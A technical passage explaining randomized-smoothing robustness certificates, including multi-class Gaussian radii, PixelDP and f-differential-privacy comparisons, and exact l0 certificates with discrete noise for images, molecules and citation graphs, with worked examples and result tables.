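With more than two classes, the leading class can win with less than half of the votes. The condition ρ(p) > 0.5 is then still sufficient, but no longer necessary. A sharper certificate also uses q, the share of the runner-up at x. Filling regions from the lowest likelihood ratio upwards gives the highest share that the runner-up can reach at x′, and the answer is stable if this stays below the leader's lowest share. For Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues obtain the radius

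(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With two classes, q = 1 − p and the formula reduces to σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The full formula gives a much larger radius than this simpler rule when the other votes are scattered across many classes. If p = 0.6 and no other class has more than 0.1, the radius rises from 0.25σ to 0.77σ. If p = 0.45 with the same limit on the other classes, the simpler rule certifies nothing, while the full formula gives 0.58σ.

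As in PixelDP, the defender then needs confidence limits that hold for all classes at once. Bojchevski and colleagues obtain them with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed failure probability α by the number of classes. With α = 0.001 and a thousand classes, each limit may fail only once in a million runs. For a class with 60% of the votes, the correction lowers the confidence limit from about 0.55 to 0.52 with 1,000 noisy copies, but only from about 0.595 to 0.593 with 100,000.

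Cohen and colleagues chose to use only p. In their experiments, most of the votes that the leader didn't get usually went to one runner-up, so 1 − p was a reasonable upper limit for q. Lee and colleagues also use only p, because they consider the multi-class guarantee hard to estimate statistically.

### Where PixelDP loses

PixelDP's proof guarantees the leading class a share of at least (p − δ)/e^ε at x′. With two classes, its limit on the losing class gives another lower bound for the leader:

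1 − δ − e^ε · (1 − p).

The prediction is stable if either bound exceeds one half. PixelDP's condition is stricter because it requires the average of the two bounds to exceed one half. At the edge of PixelDP's Laplace radius, the bounds are 0.3 and 0.7. Their average is only one half, but the second bound proves that the leading class keeps at least 70% of the votes.

Using only the second bound gives a larger radius. With Laplace noise δ = 0 and ε = r/b, so the losing share stays below one half as long as e^(r/b) · (1 − p) < 0.5, which means

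r < b · ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

At p = 0.9, the losing share of 0.1 can grow fivefold, to 0.5, so the radius is b · ln 5, or about 1.61b, compared with PixelDP's 1.10b.

The greedy rule shows that this radius is tight, meaning that no proof based on p alone can certify a larger one. If the attacker increases one coordinate by r, the noisy copies in which that coordinate is at or above its attacked value have the lowest likelihood ratio, e^(−r/b). These copies make up half of the distribution at x′, so their probability under x is e^(−r/b)/2, which equals 1 − p when r is the radius above. A base classifier that assigns exactly these copies to the losing class therefore has the observed vote share at x and a tie at x′.

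For Gaussian noise, PixelDP loses much more through its noise recipe. Its radius of 0.39σ at p = 0.9 uses ε = 0.95 and δ = 0.065, but at that noise level and distance the exact δ is only about 0.0015. The exact formula, which *Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics* (2024) attributes to Balle and Wang, is

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2), with μ = r/σ.

PixelDP's condition would certify a radius of 1.05σ with this formula and no other change. Bounding only the losing class then raises the radius to the tight value of 1.28σ, with ε of about 0.82 and δ of about 0.27. Differential privacy can therefore give the tight radius with a single pair (ε, δ), provided it is the right pair for the observed p.

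### The whole trade-off curve

The curve behind f-differential privacy makes it unnecessary to choose a pair in advance. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define this trade-off curve for any two distributions: T(α) is the lowest miss rate of any test whose false-alarm rate is at most α. The translation between classifiers and tests then gives

ρ(p) = T(1 − p).

The curve is the set of pointwise certificates for all values of p at once. An algorithm is f-differentially private if the curve for every pair of neighbouring inputs lies on or above a stated curve. (The f in this name stands for that curve, not for the base classifier.)

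One (ε, δ) pair bounds the curve from below by a straight line and its mirror image, which comes from swapping x and x′. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) gives the curve equivalent to the pair as the largest of 0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α and e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α). With α = 1 − p, the last two expressions are the two bounds in PixelDP's proof. If δ is exact, each line touches the true curve at one point and lies below it elsewhere. *Sharp Composition Bounds for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion* (2020) describes a collection of pairs as equivalent to the upper envelope of their curves.

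For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and an attack of length σ, the exact δ at ε = 1 is 0.127. The table compares the lowest possible vote share at x′ with the better of the two bounds from this (ε, δ) pair.

| Vote share at x | From the full curve | From the pair (1, 0.127) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.515 | 0.465 |
| 0.93 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| 0.99 | 0.908 | 0.846 |

The pair is almost exact at 0.93. At 0.85 it fails to certify an answer that the full curve certifies.

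Lyu and colleagues derive a robustness condition from the curve. The leading class keeps at least T(1 − p) of the vote and any other class gets at most 1 − T(q), so the answer is stable if T(1 − p) > 1 − T(q). With two classes, T(1 − p) only has to exceed one half, which removes PixelDP's double counting.

The full curve matters even more when a classifier uses several noisy steps. Dong and colleagues point out that in general no single (ε, δ) pair exactly describes the combined privacy of several steps, so reducing each step to a pair before combining them loses information. The full curves can be combined without this loss. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses this property for a diffusion model, which starts from pure noise and reconstructs the image in many steps, each guided by the input.

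### Divergence bounds

Computing the full curve requires the probability of every constant-ratio region under both inputs. When that is too hard, a defender can summarize the difference between the two noise distributions in one number, an f-divergence, which is the average of a convex function of the likelihood ratio. The best-known example is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the ratio's logarithm. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020) develop this approach in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* to extend smoothing to many more kinds of noise and attack.

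The method relies on a post-processing property like the one in differential privacy. Running the base classifier on noisy copies of x and x′ cannot increase the divergence between their distributions. So if the leading class has share p at x and s at x′, the divergence between the vote distributions (p, 1 − p) and (s, 1 − s) is at most the divergence between the noise distributions. The lowest s that satisfies this condition is a valid bound, but it is usually looser than ρ(p), because a vote share can satisfy the condition even if no classifier achieves it. Dong and colleagues cite a theorem by David Blackwell which implies that the trade-off curve contains at least as much information as any such divergence. Bojchevski and colleagues describe the divergence method as giving up tightness for a shorter running time.

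How far a divergence-based certificate falls below the tight one depends on the divergence, a choice that Hayes (2020) examines in *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees*. For Gaussian noise, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two inputs is r²/(2σ²) in either order. But between vote shares of p = 0.9 and 0.5, it is 0.368 with the clean input first and 0.511 with the attacked input first, so the two orders certify radii of 0.86σ and 1.01σ. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) restates an earlier certificate by Li and colleagues that uses the Rényi divergence, a related family with an adjustable parameter. With the best parameter, that certificate gives a radius of 1.03σ, a fifth below the tight 1.28σ.

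## Lee et al.'s certificate for changes to a few coordinates

The greedy rule gives the exact bound for any noise if we can list the regions of constant likelihood ratio and their probabilities. An ImageNet photograph has too many possible noisy copies to enumerate, so the regions must be derived from the structure of the noise. Lee et al. chose noise that changes each coordinate with the same probability and makes all wrong values equally likely, which makes the regions easy to describe.

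### The noise

Suppose each coordinate can take K + 1 values, so K is 1 for a black-or-white pixel and 255 for a colour value. The noise acts on each coordinate independently:

- With probability α, the coordinate keeps its value.
- Otherwise it takes one of the K other values, each with probability β = (1 − α)/K.

A conference reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper illustrated the noise with the string "quickbrownfox". With α = 0.8, one noisy copy might be "qufckbvownfox". A replacement letter is no more likely to be near the original in the alphabet than far from it. Similarly, a colour value of 10 is as likely to become 250 as 11.

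This suits l0 attacks because the noise can produce any change to a coordinate, however large. If an attacker turns a black pixel white, the noise makes the same change to the clean image with probability β. For one attacked coordinate, the likelihood ratio is α/β if the noisy copy has the clean value there, β/α if it has the attacker's value, and 1 if it has any other value.

### One pair of inputs stands for every attack

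Reordering the coordinates doesn't change any probability, and neither does renaming the values within a coordinate. Any clean input and any attacked input that differ in r places can therefore be relabelled as the canonical pair

x = (0, 0, …, 0) and x′ = (1, …, 1, 0, …, 0), with r ones.

The pointwise certificate ρ(p) is the same for all pairs at l0 distance r, so the roughly 740 trillion ways to change two colour values in an ImageNet photograph share one bound. A smaller attack never does more damage than a larger one, because a classifier can imitate the smaller attack by discarding an attacked coordinate and drawing fresh noise in its place. The regional certificate for radius r is therefore the pointwise certificate for the canonical pair.

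We can index the regions by two counts, the number u of coordinates in which a noisy copy differs from x and the number v in which it differs from x′. With d coordinates, the copy has probability α^(d−u) · β^u under x and α^(d−v) · β^v under x′, so its likelihood ratio is (α/β)^(v−u).

For example, take three bits with α = 0.8, x = 000 and x′ = 100. The copies 010 and 001 both have u = 1 and v = 2. Each has probability 0.128 under x and 0.032 under x′, a ratio of 4.

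The remaining task is to count the copies in each region. Let i be the number of unattacked coordinates that the noise changed, and j the number of attacked coordinates with a third value, neither clean nor attacked. Then u − i − j attacked coordinates have the attacker's value and v − i − j have the clean one. These numbers and j must add up to r, so j = u + v − 2i − r. The size of the region is the sum, over all possible i, of

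[ r! / ((u−i−j)! (v−i−j)! j!) ] · (K−1)^j · [ (d−r)! / ((d−r−i)! i!) ] · K^i.

The first two factors count the arrangements of the attacked coordinates, and the last two count the arrangements of the other coordinates. There are at most (d + 1)² regions, which is about 23 billion for an ImageNet photograph. Most are empty when r is small, because u and v can differ by at most r. For r = 1, at most about 450,000 regions are nonempty.

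If an input has independent parts, its ratio is the product of the parts' ratios. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* uses this to multiply a discrete ratio by a Gaussian one for inputs with both discrete and continuous parts.

### A table of thresholds

All likelihood ratios are positive and finite, so the bound ρ(p) rises strictly with p and equals one half at exactly one vote share. An answer is certified for r changes whenever its vote share is above that threshold. The algorithm finds the threshold by filling the regions in order of likelihood ratio until the share at x′ reaches one half, then taking the share at x.

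The threshold depends on d, K, α and r, but not on the image or the network. Lee and colleagues needed about four days to compute one ImageNet threshold, for a single α and r, and less than a second for a small black-and-white image. Each computation has to run only once, and Lee and colleagues released the ImageNet thresholds with their code. Certifying a photograph then takes only the usual sampling and a look at the table. (Bojchevski and colleagues later found a much faster way to compute the thresholds.)

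For one changed coordinate and α up to one half, the threshold is 0.5 + α − β. On ImageNet, this gives 0.898 for α = 0.4 and 0.596 for α = 0.1. Heavier noise, meaning a smaller α, lowers the vote share required for a certificate but also makes a high vote share harder to reach.

### Why the arithmetic has to be exact

With α = 0.4, a typical noisy copy of an ImageNet photograph has a probability of about 10^(−261,000). Standard double-precision numbers cannot represent anything below about 10^(−324), so a direct calculation would round the probability to zero. Taking logarithms avoids the zeros, but Lee and colleagues rejected that approach because rounding errors would accumulate without a known limit, and a threshold slightly too low could lead to certifying an answer that isn't stable.

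Lee et al. use integers of unlimited size instead. If α is a multiple of 0.01, multiplying both α and β by 100K gives integers. For α = 0.4 and K = 255, these are 10,200 and 60. Every probability in the calculation becomes a product of such integers, and one half becomes half of (100K)^d. The only division is in the last, partly filled region, where a binary search that rounds up replaces it. Rounding to 20 decimal places is also upwards, so the published threshold can be very slightly too strict but never too lenient.

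Floating-point rounding can also invalidate a certificate when the noise is added. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a base classifier that tests whether a number could be the rounded sum of 210/255 and some noise. With 100,000 noisy copies, the usual Gaussian procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, but the smoothed classifier predicts a different class at 0, which is only 0.82 away. Rounding left traces in the noisy copies that showed which input they came from, so the distributions for the two inputs overlapped much less than the theory assumes. Lee and colleagues' noise avoids this problem because the noisy copies of any two inputs come from the same finite set of values. Voráček and Hein also give a sound version of Gaussian smoothing, which requires almost no extra computation for images.

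### Worked example: bits that survive with probability 0.8

Let each coordinate be a bit, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Unattacked bits contribute the same factor to both probabilities, so only the attacked bits affect their ratio.

With one attacked bit, there are two regions. In the first, the noisy copy has the bit's clean value, which has probability 0.8 under x and 0.2 under x′, a ratio of 4. In the second, it has the attacker's value, which has probability 0.2 under x and 0.8 under x′, a ratio of 1/4. The worst-case classifier assigns the leading class to the whole first region, which gives that class probability 0.8 at x and 0.2 at x′. To reach one half at x′, the class needs another 0.3 from the second region, which adds 0.3/4 = 0.075 at x. The threshold is therefore 0.8 + 0.075 = 0.875.

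Four attacked bits give five regions:

| Attacked bits that differ from x | Probability under x | Probability under x′ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4096 | 0.0016 | 256 |
| 1 | 0.4096 | 0.0256 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.1536 | 0.1536 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0256 | 0.4096 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.4096 | 1/256 |

The first three regions contribute 0.9728 at x and 0.1808 at x′. The remaining 0.3192 needed to reach 0.5 at x′ comes from the fourth region, which adds 0.3192/16 ≈ 0.01995 at x, so the threshold is about 0.9928.

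The same calculation gives 0.96875 for two attacked bits and about 0.9922 for three. The thresholds for three and four are nearly equal because, with three attacked bits, the filling has to continue into the last region, where the ratio is 1/64. The other regions together hold 0.488 of the distribution at x′, just short of one half.

### The same noise under PixelDP's condition

Lecuyer and colleagues did not use this noise, but their robustness condition applies to it. Changing one bit alters the probability of any noisy copy by at most a factor of α/β = 4, so the noise is (ε, 0)-differentially private with ε = ln 4. By group privacy, r changes have ε = r · ln 4. With two classes, PixelDP's condition becomes

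p > 16^r · (1 − p), or p > 16^r / (16^r + 1).

That is about 0.941 for one changed bit and 0.996 for two, compared with tight thresholds of 0.875 and 0.969.

Most of this loss comes from the double counting described earlier. If the proof bounds only the losing class's share, which can grow at most fourfold per changed bit, the condition is 4^r · (1 − p) < 0.5. For one, two and three changes, p must then exceed 0.875, 0.96875 and 0.9922, which are exactly the tight thresholds. For four changes, this one-sided condition requires p to exceed 0.998, while the tight threshold is 0.9928.

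The two differ because the privacy bound allows for all of the losing class's votes growing by the full factor of 4^r. Only noisy copies with the attacker's value in every attacked bit become that much more likely, and they make up 0.8^r of the distribution at x′. For r = 3, that is 0.512, enough to give the losing class half of the votes. For r = 4, it is 0.4096, so reaching half also requires copies whose probability grows by a smaller factor.

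The table compares the vote share each proof requires. Its last column uses Gaussian noise of matching strength, which the next part explains.

| Changed bits | Tight | One-sided privacy | PixelDP | Gaussian, tight for l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8750 | 0.8750 | 0.9412 | 0.954 |
| 2 | 0.9688 | 0.9688 | 0.9961 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 0.9922 | 0.9922 | 0.9998 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.9928 | 0.9980 | 0.99998 | 0.9996 |

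Sampling increases these differences. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the lower bound on the vote share is only 0.99993. With that bound, the tight certificate covers nine changed bits, while the one-sided privacy bound covers six, the Gaussian certificate five and PixelDP's condition three.

### Rounding Gaussian noise

As a baseline, Lee and colleagues convert Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian certificate from l2 to l0. Flipping r bits moves the input an l2 distance of √r, so covering r flips takes an l2 radius of √r.

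Now suppose the base classifier first rounds each noisy value to the nearer of 0 and 1. A bit keeps its value if the noise doesn't push it past 0.5, which happens with probability Φ(0.5/σ). Rounded Gaussian noise is therefore the same as the discrete noise with α = Φ(0.5/σ), and α = 0.8 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.594. The classifier and its vote share are the same under both descriptions, but each description has its own certificate.

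The discrete certificate is always at least as strong as the Gaussian one. Both compute the lowest vote share at x′ among classifiers with vote share p at x. The Gaussian certificate minimizes over all classifiers, while the discrete one minimizes over only those that first round the noisy input to zeros and ones, so its minimum cannot be lower. The worst-case classifier for Gaussian noise adds up the exact noisy values in the attacked coordinates and compares the total with a cutoff, which a classifier that receives only zeros and ones can't do.

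The argument assumes that the classifier rounds, but it doesn't show that rounding is a good idea. A network given the unrounded values has more information and may reach a higher vote share, so an experiment is needed to measure the trade-off.

### Results on images

Lee and colleagues tested this on MNIST with every pixel set to black or white, using a small convolutional network and α = 0.8. They chose this α because it gave the best Gaussian certificates on a separate set of images, so the choice did not favour their own method. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for each number of changed pixels, and the last column gives the mean certified radius.

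| Training noise and certificate | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels | 7 pixels | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete noise, discrete certificate | 92.1 | 77.4 | 53.9 | 52.4 | 35.7 | 20.2 | 9.7 | 3.456 |
| Discrete noise, Gaussian certificate | 83.0 | 55.7 | 27.2 | 11.9 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.799 |
| Gaussian noise, Gaussian certificate | 88.4 | 70.1 | 46.4 | 25.2 | 7.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.378 |

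The first two rows describe the same network, so the difference between them comes entirely from the proof. The last two rows use the same proof, and the network that saw unrounded noise did better, which suggests that rounding discards useful information. The tighter certificate more than made up for this loss. The thresholds also explain why accuracy in the first row hardly falls between three and four changed pixels. The other rows are zero from six changes onwards because 100,000 samples can certify at most five changed bits under the Gaussian proof.

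The exhaustive search described earlier tried all 306,936 pairs of pixels in each image and found a true accuracy of 92.6% under the worst pair. For two changes, the discrete certificate therefore falls 15 percentage points short of the true accuracy, and the Gaussian certificate falls 37 points short on the same network.

On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with five noise levels and evaluated them on every hundredth validation image. The Gaussian row shows the best result from Cohen and colleagues' networks at each radius. All figures are percentages, listed by the number of changed colour values.

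| Noise | No attack | 1 value | 2 values | 3 values | 4 values | 5 values | 6 values | 7 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 66.6 | 41.2 | 38.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 0.4 | 65.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 | 33.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.2 | 51.6 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 0.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 27.0 | 21.8 | 21.2 | 19.0 | 17.6 |
| α = 0.1 | 35.0 | 31.4 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 21.2 | 18.2 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
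| Gaussian, best | – | 37.2 | 29.2 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 15.4 | 13.8 |

The main comparison is 53.8% against 37.2% for one changed colour value. No single network gives the best discrete result at every radius. The network with α = 0.4 is best for one change but certifies nothing beyond three, while the one with α = 0.2 certifies up to seven but has lower ordinary accuracy. Every zero in the table results from limited sampling. For α = 0.4 and four changes, the threshold is about 0.99999, which 100,000 copies can't establish even if they all agree.

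Two conference reviewers doubted that Gaussian noise was a fair baseline, since Cohen and colleagues designed their certificate for l2 attacks. One of them also asked for comparisons with defences that resist l0 attacks in practice but have no certificate. The concern about fairness has some merit for ImageNet, where both the noise and the proof differ, but it matters less for MNIST, where the first two rows differ only in the proof.

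### Stronger guarantees for classifiers with a known structure

Knowing more about the base classifier than its vote share rules out some worst-case candidates and can raise the bound. One very weak assumption is that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same noisy copy. The greedy solution may violate this by splitting one copy between two classes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, rule out such splits, which turns the calculation into a 0-1 knapsack problem, where each item is either included whole or left out. The gain is negligible for MNIST, where even the most likely noisy copy has a probability of only about 10^(−76).

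A decision tree offers far more structure. It asks about one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives a score. With binary features and the discrete noise, each node sends the input down the correct branch with probability α and down the other with probability 1 − α. The average score at a node is therefore

α · (score of the correct branch) + (1 − α) · (score of the other branch).

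Working upwards from the leaves gives the exact average for the whole tree, without any sampling.

Lee and colleagues also compute the exact worst attack when the tree uses each feature at most once. For every node and every r, their algorithm finds the lowest score an attacker can cause with at most r changes. If the attacker doesn't change the node's own feature, the algorithm tries every way of dividing the r changes between the two branches. If the attacker does change it, the algorithm swaps α and 1 − α and divides the remaining r − 1 changes. This division is valid because no feature appears twice in the tree, so no change can affect both branches.

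For example, suppose a tree has a single question, the correct branch scores 0.9, the other scores 0.6, and α = 0.8. The smoothed score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, which is below the general threshold of 0.875. The general bound allows the score to fall to 0.36 after one change. But the only change that matters swaps the two weights, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. This is above 0.5, so the answer is stable.

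Lee and colleagues applied this to Bace, a dataset of 1,513 molecules that records which inhibit the enzyme β-secretase 1. Each molecule is represented by a 1,024-bit fingerprint that marks which chemical substructures it contains. Chemists usually judge such predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. They measured the lowest AUC an attacker could cause by changing up to r bits in each of a limited share of the test molecules.

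Changing one bit always moved an ordinary decision tree's score to 0 for a positive molecule or to 1 for a negative one, so further changes could not make the score worse. The smoothed tree was consistently more robust, even though it was evaluated against the exact worst case and the ordinary tree only against attacks found by a simple greedy search. However, the guarantee is stated in terms of changed fingerprint bits, and changing one atom usually alters several of them.

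One reviewer was ambivalent about this result, noting that smoothing is attractive mainly because it works for large neural networks, that there may be better ways to certify trees, and that using each feature only once is restrictive. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, allow features to be reused in a simpler model, which averages many decision stumps, or trees with one question each. They group the stumps that use the same feature. Because the noise is independent across features, the groups' outputs are independent, and a short calculation gives the exact distribution of their sum. On the task of telling two MNIST digits apart, computing vote shares exactly instead of estimating them from 100,000 samples raised the average certified l2 radius by 33.1%.

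Horváth and colleagues certify categorical features without noise. Each feature adds its own term to the score, so the worst attack on r features combines the r most damaging changes. On Adult, a census dataset with eight categorical features, accuracy averaged over the two classes was 77.5% without an attack. Certified accuracy was 66.0% for one changed category and 51.4% for two.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) applies the binary noise to training labels. Its base classifier is the whole procedure of training a model and classifying one example, with the list of labels as input, so the l0 distance is the number of labels an attacker has flipped. Retraining a large network on thousands of noisy label lists would be impractical, but for a linear model a formula can bound the vote share. In classifying dogs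 versus fish, certified accuracy was 81.3% against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier to below 1%. The radius comes from a Kullback-Leibler bound, which is looser than Lee and colleagues' certificate. When each label is kept with probability 0.8, this bound requires a vote share of 0.950 to cover one flipped label, while the tight threshold is 0.875.

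## Why independent noise makes the certificate cheap to compute

The worked example used only the four attacked bits, and leaving out the other bits is valid for inputs of any size. Lee and colleagues index their regions by counts over all d coordinates, whereas Bojchevski and colleagues count only over the coordinates that the attacker changed and obtain the same certificate in milliseconds instead of days.

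### Unchanged coordinates cancel

Let C be the set of r coordinates in which x and x′ differ, and write Pr[x → z] for the probability that the noise turns x into the noisy copy z. With independent noise, this probability has one factor per coordinate:

Pr[x → z] = product over all i of Pr[xᵢ → zᵢ].

Outside C, xᵢ and x′ᵢ are equal, so the factors for x and x′ are equal too. The likelihood ratio divides one product by the other, and these d − r factors cancel:

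Pr[x → z] / Pr[x′ → z] = product over i in C of Pr[xᵢ → zᵢ] / Pr[x′ᵢ → zᵢ].

Two noisy copies with the same values on C therefore have the same ratio, whatever they contain elsewhere, and can share a region. The greedy rule also needs the probability of each region. Summing over everything that the noise can produce outside C gives a factor of 1, so a region's probability depends only on the values on C. The bound ρ(p) is then a function of the vote share, the noise and the r attacked coordinates, and d does not appear in it. (The dimension can still affect the vote share itself, because f has to classify the whole noisy copy.)

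If three bits each survive with probability 0.8, and x = 000 and x′ = 100, Lee and colleagues' counts put the copy 000 in one region, 010 and 001 in a second, and 011 in a third. These regions have probabilities 0.512, 0.256 and 0.032 under x, and all three have a ratio of 4. Because the factors for the two unchanged bits cancel in the ratio, the regions merge into one, "the first bit is 0", with probability 0.8. Merging regions with equal ratios leaves the bound unchanged, because the greedy rule orders regions only by ratio. In this example, it reduces six regions to two.

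For bits with a single flip probability, the ratio depends only on how many of the r attacked bits the noise flipped, so there are r + 1 regions with binomial probabilities. For coordinates with more than two possible values, the ratio is (α/β)^(s−t), where s is the number of attacked coordinates that have their clean value in the noisy copy and t is the number that have the attacker's value. The difference s − t runs from −r to r, so there are 2r + 1 regions regardless of how many values a coordinate can take.

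For one changed colour value on ImageNet and α = 0.4, the whole calculation has three rows:

| Noisy value at the attacked coordinate | Probability under x | Probability under x′ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 0.4000 | 0.0024 | 170 |
| A third value | 0.5976 | 0.5976 | 1 |
| Attacker's value | 0.0024 | 0.4000 | 1/170 |

The first row contributes 0.0024 at x′, so the second must contribute the other 0.4976 to reach one half. The threshold is therefore 0.4 + 0.4976, or about 0.898. Lee and colleagues get the same value from a much longer calculation.

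Cancellation also removes the extremely small numbers that led Lee and colleagues to use exact integers. With seven attacked values, the smallest probability in the calculation is β⁷, about 4 × 10^(−19).

### The saving in practice

On ImageNet, Bojchevski and colleagues compared their method with Lee and colleagues' method and Dvijotham and colleagues' divergence bound. The times below are for computing the certificate once the vote share is known.

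| Certificate | Time | 1 changed value | 3 values | 5 values | 7 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dvijotham and colleagues | 28 ms | 36% | 22% | 14% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 days | 54% | 34% | 24% | 18% |
| Bojchevski and colleagues | 2.5 ms | 54% | 34% | 24% | 18% |

The last two rows have identical accuracies because both methods solve the same minimization exactly. Dvijotham and colleagues had accepted a looser certificate to compute it faster, which is unnecessary for this noise.

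For ImageNet alone, the saving matters less than the table suggests, because the thresholds can be reused. It matters much more when d is larger or varies between inputs, as it does for text and graphs. A graph's adjacency matrix has a 1 for each pair of nodes connected by an edge and a 0 for every other pair. For a graph with 2,810 nodes, the matrix has about 7.9 million entries, and the older method allows for up to 62 trillion regions.

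Sampling then takes most of the time. On Cora-ML, a citation network of that size, certifying all test nodes with a million noisy copies took less than 25 minutes, or about 0.54 seconds per node. Nodes with the same vote counts share a certificate, so the radii need to be computed only once for each distinct count.

### Separate noise for ones and zeros

In Cora-ML, nodes are machine-learning papers and edges are citations. Each node has 2,879 binary attributes that record which words appear in the paper's abstract. A graph neural network predicts a paper's subject from its own words and those of the papers connected to it. Both the edges and the attributes are sparse, since an average paper has about six of 2,809 possible edges and about 51 of the 2,879 words.

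*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) flips the connection status of every pair of nodes with the same probability. On Cora-ML, a flip probability of 1% adds about 0.01 × 2,810 ≈ 28 random edges to each node. The noise removes hardly any real edges, but five out of six neighbours are now random. Even with this much noise, guaranteeing a majority after one changed edge requires a vote share of 0.995, and the certificate covers at most two changes even if a million noisy copies all agree.

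Bojchevski and colleagues instead use two flip probabilities, p₋ for turning a 1 into a 0 and p₊ for turning a 0 into a 1. On sparse data, p₋ can be large while p₊ stays small. In the threat model, the attacker can add up to r_a ones and delete up to r_d ones.

Two flip probabilities might seem to require tracking flips of added and deleted bits separately. In fact the total is enough. Suppose the attacker has added a 1, so the clean bit is 0. If the noise leaves the clean value in place, the likelihood ratio for that bit is (1 − p₊)/p₋. If it flips the bit, the ratio is p₊/(1 − p₋). A flip therefore multiplies the ratio by

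κ = p₊p₋ / ((1 − p₊)(1 − p₋)).

For a deleted 1, the two ratios are (1 − p₋)/p₊ and p₋/(1 − p₊), and dividing the second by the first gives the same κ. With q flips among all the attacked bits, the ratio is

((1 − p₊)/p₋)^(r_a) · ((1 − p₋)/p₊)^(r_d) · κ^q.

There are thus r_a + r_d + 1 regions, one for each q. If p₊ + p₋ is below 1, κ is also below 1 and the ratio falls with every flip. The algorithm can then visit the regions in the order q = 0, 1, 2 and so on, without sorting, and stop when it has assigned the vote share p. (If the two probabilities add up to exactly 1, every ratio is 1. The noisy copy then contains no information about the input, so the certificate is unlimited and the classifier is useless.)

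The number of flips q follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials with unequal success probabilities. Under x, r_a trials have success probability p₊ and r_d have p₋. Under x′, q counts the attacked bits that keep the attacker's value, so these probabilities become 1 − p₋ and 1 − p₊, respectively. Bojchevski and colleagues compute the distribution of q with a short recursion.

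With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, an attack that adds one bit and deletes another gives three regions:

| Attacked bits flipped by the noise | Probability under x | Probability under x′ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.396 | 0.006 | 66 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.396 | 1/66 |

The middle region combines two events that both have a ratio of 1. The noise flips only the deleted bit with probability 0.594 and only the added bit with probability 0.004. The threshold is 0.396 + 0.494 = 0.890.

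The same approach works for coordinates with more than two values, with one flip probability for zeros and another for all other values. The attacker then has three budgets, one each for turning zeros into nonzero values, turning nonzero values into zeros, and replacing one nonzero value with another. For r changes in total, computing the certificate requires at most (r + 1)² regions.

### How the two budgets trade off

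The next table gives the vote share needed to guarantee a majority against attacks of a single kind, for two noise settings that Bojchevski and colleagues used on Cora-ML's attributes.

| Changed bits | Equal flipping, 0.1 | Deletions, p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6 | Additions, p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.697 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 0.9938 | 0.816 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 0.9993 | 0.889 | 0.990 |
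| 4 | 0.99992 | 0.933 | 0.9995 |
| 5 | 0.99999 | 0.959 | 0.9995 |

Unequal flipping makes all these thresholds easier to meet and preserves more of the data's structure. Equal flipping at 0.1 adds about 283 wrong words to a typical paper that has 51. Unequal flipping adds about 28 wrong words and keeps about 20 of the original 51.

To certify an ordinary l0 radius of 2, the defender must check every split of the two changes between additions and deletions. The thresholds are 0.816 for two deletions, 0.890 for one of each and 0.986 for two additions, so the l0 certificate requires the highest, 0.986. Separate budgets for additions and deletions let a defender report the much stronger guarantee against deletions.

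Bojchevski and colleagues computed the largest certified radius for each node and averaged these radii. The attacker may change the attributes of any paper in the graph, and each radius counts changes over the whole graph.

| Noise on the attributes | Mean radius for deletions | Mean radius for additions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flipping, 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
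| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The experiments with equal flipping used 0.1 because larger values reduced ordinary accuracy too much. Levine and Feizi's method, which also treats ones and zeros alike, reached 2.01 for both kinds of change.

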